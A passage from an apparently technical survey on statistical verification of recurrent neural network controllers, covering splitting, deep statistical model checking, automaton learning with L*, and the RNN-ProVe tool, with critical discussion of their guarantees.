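1. Start 1,000 runs just after a warning and keep those that are silent at the next step, about 100 of them.
2. Start 1,000 new runs from copies of the survivors, and again keep the silent ones.
3. Continue through all seven steps, then multiply the seven surviving fractions.

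This takes 7,000 one-step simulations and gives a typical relative error of about 25%. Plain sampling would need about 160 million runs for the same precision. Each copy has to include the environment's state, the hidden state and the monitor's state, since all three affect what happens next.

Splitting works well here because it is obvious which runs are getting closer to failure. This may be hard to tell in a trained network with 64 unlabelled units. If the score that defines the stages ignores the part of the memory that is failing, splitting can be little better than plain sampling. *Statistical Verification of Neural Networks* uses a form of splitting to estimate how often inputs from a given distribution violate a property. That setting is simpler because the property itself supplies a score and there is no run to follow.

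### Sampling trained controllers

Gros and colleagues combined statistical model checking with trained networks and called the method deep statistical model checking. The environment is a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities. The simulator gets each action from the network, which it treats as a black box, so the network's internal structure doesn't matter.

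The method was tested on Racetrack, a game in which a vehicle must reach a goal line without hitting a wall. At each step the network picks one of nine accelerations, which has a 20% chance of having no effect because the road is slippery. The probability of success was estimated from every cell of the map to within 0.01 at 95% confidence, with each run limited to 10,000 steps.

The estimates revealed faults that did not show in the training statistics. On one map, 20,000 extra training episodes slightly raised the average return, but in an area near the start the probability of reaching the goal fell below 0.25. Gros and colleagues also tested a network on a slippery road, where acceleration failed half the time. They compared its results with those of the best possible controller, which they computed by ordinary model checking. Far from the goal line the network did much worse than the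 optimum, so the slippery road alone did not explain its crashes.

The method scaled well to models with almost 150 million states. The number of runs needed per starting cell hardly changed with the size of the map, but runs got longer on larger maps, so the time per cell grew linearly. Half-trained networks were the hardest to assess, because a controller that nearly always succeeds or nearly always crashes takes few runs to judge.

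The networks in these experiments were feed-forward and received the vehicle's exact position and speed. The theory also allows controllers that depend on the history, and for a recurrent network the simulator would only need to store h between queries and reset it at the start of each run. The method also needs a formal, executable model of the decision problem, as *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) notes, and this requirement is harder to meet.

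Vengertsev and Sherman (2020), in *Recurrent Neural Network Properties and Their Verification with Monte Carlo Techniques*, sampled recurrent networks directly, modelling each as a system of states and transitions. Sampling a small fraction of the model was usually enough to estimate properties of single states accurately, but temporal properties, which concern sequences, required up to 20% of the computations.

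That percentage describes two networks that predict the next character in a text. Vengertsev and Sherman concluded that neither network satisfied the properties often enough to count as safe. The percentage isn't a general requirement, because the number of runs given by the Hoeffding formula doesn't depend on how many computations are possible. The difference between the two kinds of property is still plausible, since a fault that needs a particular sequence of inputs is often rarer than one visible in a single state.

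### Learning an automaton from queries

Sampling can also guide a search for violations. Two methods from 2020 do this with L*, Dana Angluin's algorithm for learning a finite automaton from queries. L* treats the network as a black box that accepts or rejects sequences of symbols, called words. It records the results in a table and treats two prefixes as the same state if every continuation tried so far gives the same result after both. When the table is complete, L* builds an automaton from it. The methods then compare the automaton with the network on a random sample of words and add to the table any word on which the two disagree.

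Mayr, Visca and Yovine (2020), in *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, use L* to learn only the overlap between the network's behaviour and the property's violations, that is, the words that the network accepts and the property forbids. There are two possible outcomes:

- If the learned automaton accepts any word, the network certainly violates the property, and the table contains a real example.
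- If the automaton accepts nothing and passes the test, then with confidence 1 − δ, the probability that a random word is a violation is at most about ln(1/δ)/m, where m is the number of words in the test.

The second bound is the same as the one plain sampling gives when no run violates the property, so learning an automaton does not strengthen a verdict of "no violation found". Learning helps when there are violations, because the automaton describes a whole family of them.

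The bound applies to words drawn from the distribution that the tester samples, which may be very different from the distribution of words the network receives in use. In one experiment, a network that had to recognise DNA sequences containing a pattern called a TATA box passed a test on about 106,000 random sequences of length 50. Real DNA is not random, and a network that rejected every random sequence would also have passed the test.

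Sampling from a different distribution can also reveal faults. A network that classified system logs accepted none of the abnormal logs in a test set of 33,600, but Mayr and colleagues found that it accepted sequences containing symbols that had appeared only in abnormal logs.

Learning the overlap can also avoid false alarms. For a network trained on the behaviour of a cruise controller, a test of 66,847 random words took about half a second and found no violations, which bounds the violation rate at 0.00007 with 99% confidence. When Mayr and colleagues instead extracted automata from the whole network and checked those, several violated the property. They generated two million words and found no violating word that both the network and one of these automata accepted.

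In *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020) learn the network's own behaviour but check each proposed automaton against the property immediately. If the automaton violates the property, they run the offending word on the network. If the network accepts the word, the violation is real. Otherwise, they use the word to correct the automaton. If the automaton satisfies the property, they sample random words to look for any that the network accepts but the automaton rejects. If they find none, they again obtain a probabilistic bound under the sampling distribution.

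The experiments compared this method with plain sampling and with extracting a complete automaton before checking it. They covered 30 networks and 138 properties, with a limit of ten minutes per check.

| Method | Average time | Cases with a violation found | Average length of the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 92 seconds | 122 | 111 symbols |
| Extract, then check | 444 seconds | 30 | 7 symbols |
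| Property-directed | 21 seconds | 109 | 11 symbols |

Plain sampling found the most violations, but these were ten times as long as those from the property-directed method and so harder to learn from. Short violations also helped reveal patterns. In 81 of the 109 cases, repeating a loop in the automaton produced a series of further violations.

The difference in time is harder to interpret because the methods used different stopping rules. As printed, plain sampling uses the Hoeffding formula with the error and confidence parameters swapped, which has no effect in the experiment because both are 0.0005. With these values, plain sampling must check about 16.6 million words without finding a violation before it passes a network. The property-directed method uses a formula for samples with no violations, which requires about 16,600 words for the first test and 1,400 more for each later one.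 Under that formula, plain sampling would have finished much sooner on networks where it found no violations, though it might also have missed some violations.

Both methods can still miss version B's fault. Suppose the symbols are the three signals and the controller accepts a sequence if it enters at the last step. Mayr and colleagues' method starts with the proposal that there are no violations, and the property-directed method starts with the two-node machine from the previous section, which satisfies the tunnel rule. In both cases only the random test can reveal the fault, and only if it includes a word that ends with a warning followed by at least seven silent steps. If the three signals are equally likely, at most one word in 4,374 ends this way. A test of 669 words, the size Mayr and colleagues used for an error of 1% at 99% confidence, would miss the fault at least 85% of the time.

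Neither study includes an environment that reacts to the network. Khmelnitsky and colleagues leave closed loops to future work.

### Sampling hidden states instead of runs

Some questions concern a single situation, such as whether a robot facing an obstacle might drive into it. The answer depends on the hidden state, so a designer could sample hidden vectors and check the controller's action for each. But most of these vectors may never occur in that situation. In version A, for example, h is always 1 while a warning is outstanding. If a designer samples h uniformly between 0 and 1, the controller enters the tunnel in half the samples, although the controller is safe. Interval bounds on the hidden state have the same weakness.

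Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, address this with a tool called RNN-ProVe, which works in three stages:

1. During training, record each environment state together with the controller's hidden state at that moment.
2. Train a classifier that takes an environment state and a hidden vector, and predicts whether the controller can have that vector in that state.
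3. For the state in question, sample hidden vectors uniformly, discard those that the classifier rejects, and report the share of the rest for which the controller picks the unwanted action.

They also prove that measuring the violating region exactly is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. To prove this, they construct a network whose output is positive exactly when its input encodes a solution. With the observation fixed, the hidden state serves as that input, so the volume of the region gives the number of solutions. This hardness is a reason to estimate the volume rather than compute it exactly, but it doesn't make any particular estimate reliable.

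The experiments used grids in which a robot sees only the neighbouring cells and must avoid obstacles. The table shows average violation rates with a million sampled vectors. Marzari and Marchesini adapted the slower method from Ko and colleagues' robustness verifier. It uses the same classifier but calculates the volume from linear bounds instead of sampling.

| Grid | All sampled vectors | Vectors accepted by the classifier | Slower method |
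|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 23.87% | 1.42% ± 1.0% | 1.43% |
| 8×8 | 21.24% | 13.37% ± 1.05% | 13.01% |
| 16×16 | 4.94% | 0.79% ± 2.61% | no result in 45 minutes |

In the 4×4 grid, the classifier accepted 127,359 of the million vectors, and this filtering removed most of the apparent violations. The grid was small enough to test feasibility exactly, and this slower method gave 1.44%, which is good evidence that the classifier worked there. RNN-ProVe took about 0.03 seconds, while the slower method took more than three minutes.

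The 16×16 result is much weaker because the margin is over three times the estimate and the classifier's error rate of 1.64% is about twice the violation rate. All the reported violations could therefore come from infeasible vectors that the classifier misclassified as feasible.

### What RNN-ProVe's guarantee covers

By the theorem, the estimate is within ε of the true value with confidence 1 − δ. The error ε has three parts: the classifier's measured error rate, the uncertainty in that rate, and the sampling error of the final estimate. Hoeffding's inequality gives the sample sizes needed to bound the last two. In the paper's example, ε is 5% and the confidence is 99.9%, with an error of 0.02 and δ = 0.0005 for each of these two parts. Each then requires ln(4000)/0.0008, or 10,368 samples. The paper incorrectly gives 10,362, but the difference is negligible.

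A more serious problem is that the theorem and the experiments calculate the percentage with different denominators. The theorem divides the volume of violating feasible hidden states by the volume of the whole hidden domain, while the experiments divide the number of violations by the number of accepted samples. In the 4×4 grid, 1.42% of the accepted vectors is about 0.18% of the million sampled. An error margin for one percentage doesn't apply to the other either, because when the classifier accepts about an eighth of the domain, a mistake covering 1% of the domain can amount to 8% of the accepted vectors.

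The quantity in the theorem is also a poor measure of safety. RNN-ProVe handles environments with finitely many observations, so a controller with a fixed initial hidden state has only countably many feasible hidden states. A countable set has zero volume, so in exact arithmetic the true value is 0 for every such controller, safe or unsafe. In practice, the tool measures the regions that the classifier accepts around the vectors it has learned from.

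Those vectors come from training, and Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that the result depends on how well training covers the feasible histories. If training contained only short silences, like the recordings of version B in the previous section, the classifier could reject the smaller values of h at which the controller enters, and RNN-ProVe would report no violations. Holding back some recordings to measure the classifier's accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would also contain only short silences. The measured error rate also applies to uniformly sampled vectors only if the validation set represents them, and recordings from training may not.

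Finally, the percentage concerns one decision in one state. It weights each accepted region by volume, however rarely the controller's hidden state falls there, so 1.42% is not the share of runs that end in a collision. That share could be far lower if the bad hidden states hardly ever occur. It could also be higher, because a run contains many decisions and the controller may reach those states often. Estimating it requires simulating whole runs from the start, which also ensures that every sampled hidden state is feasible.
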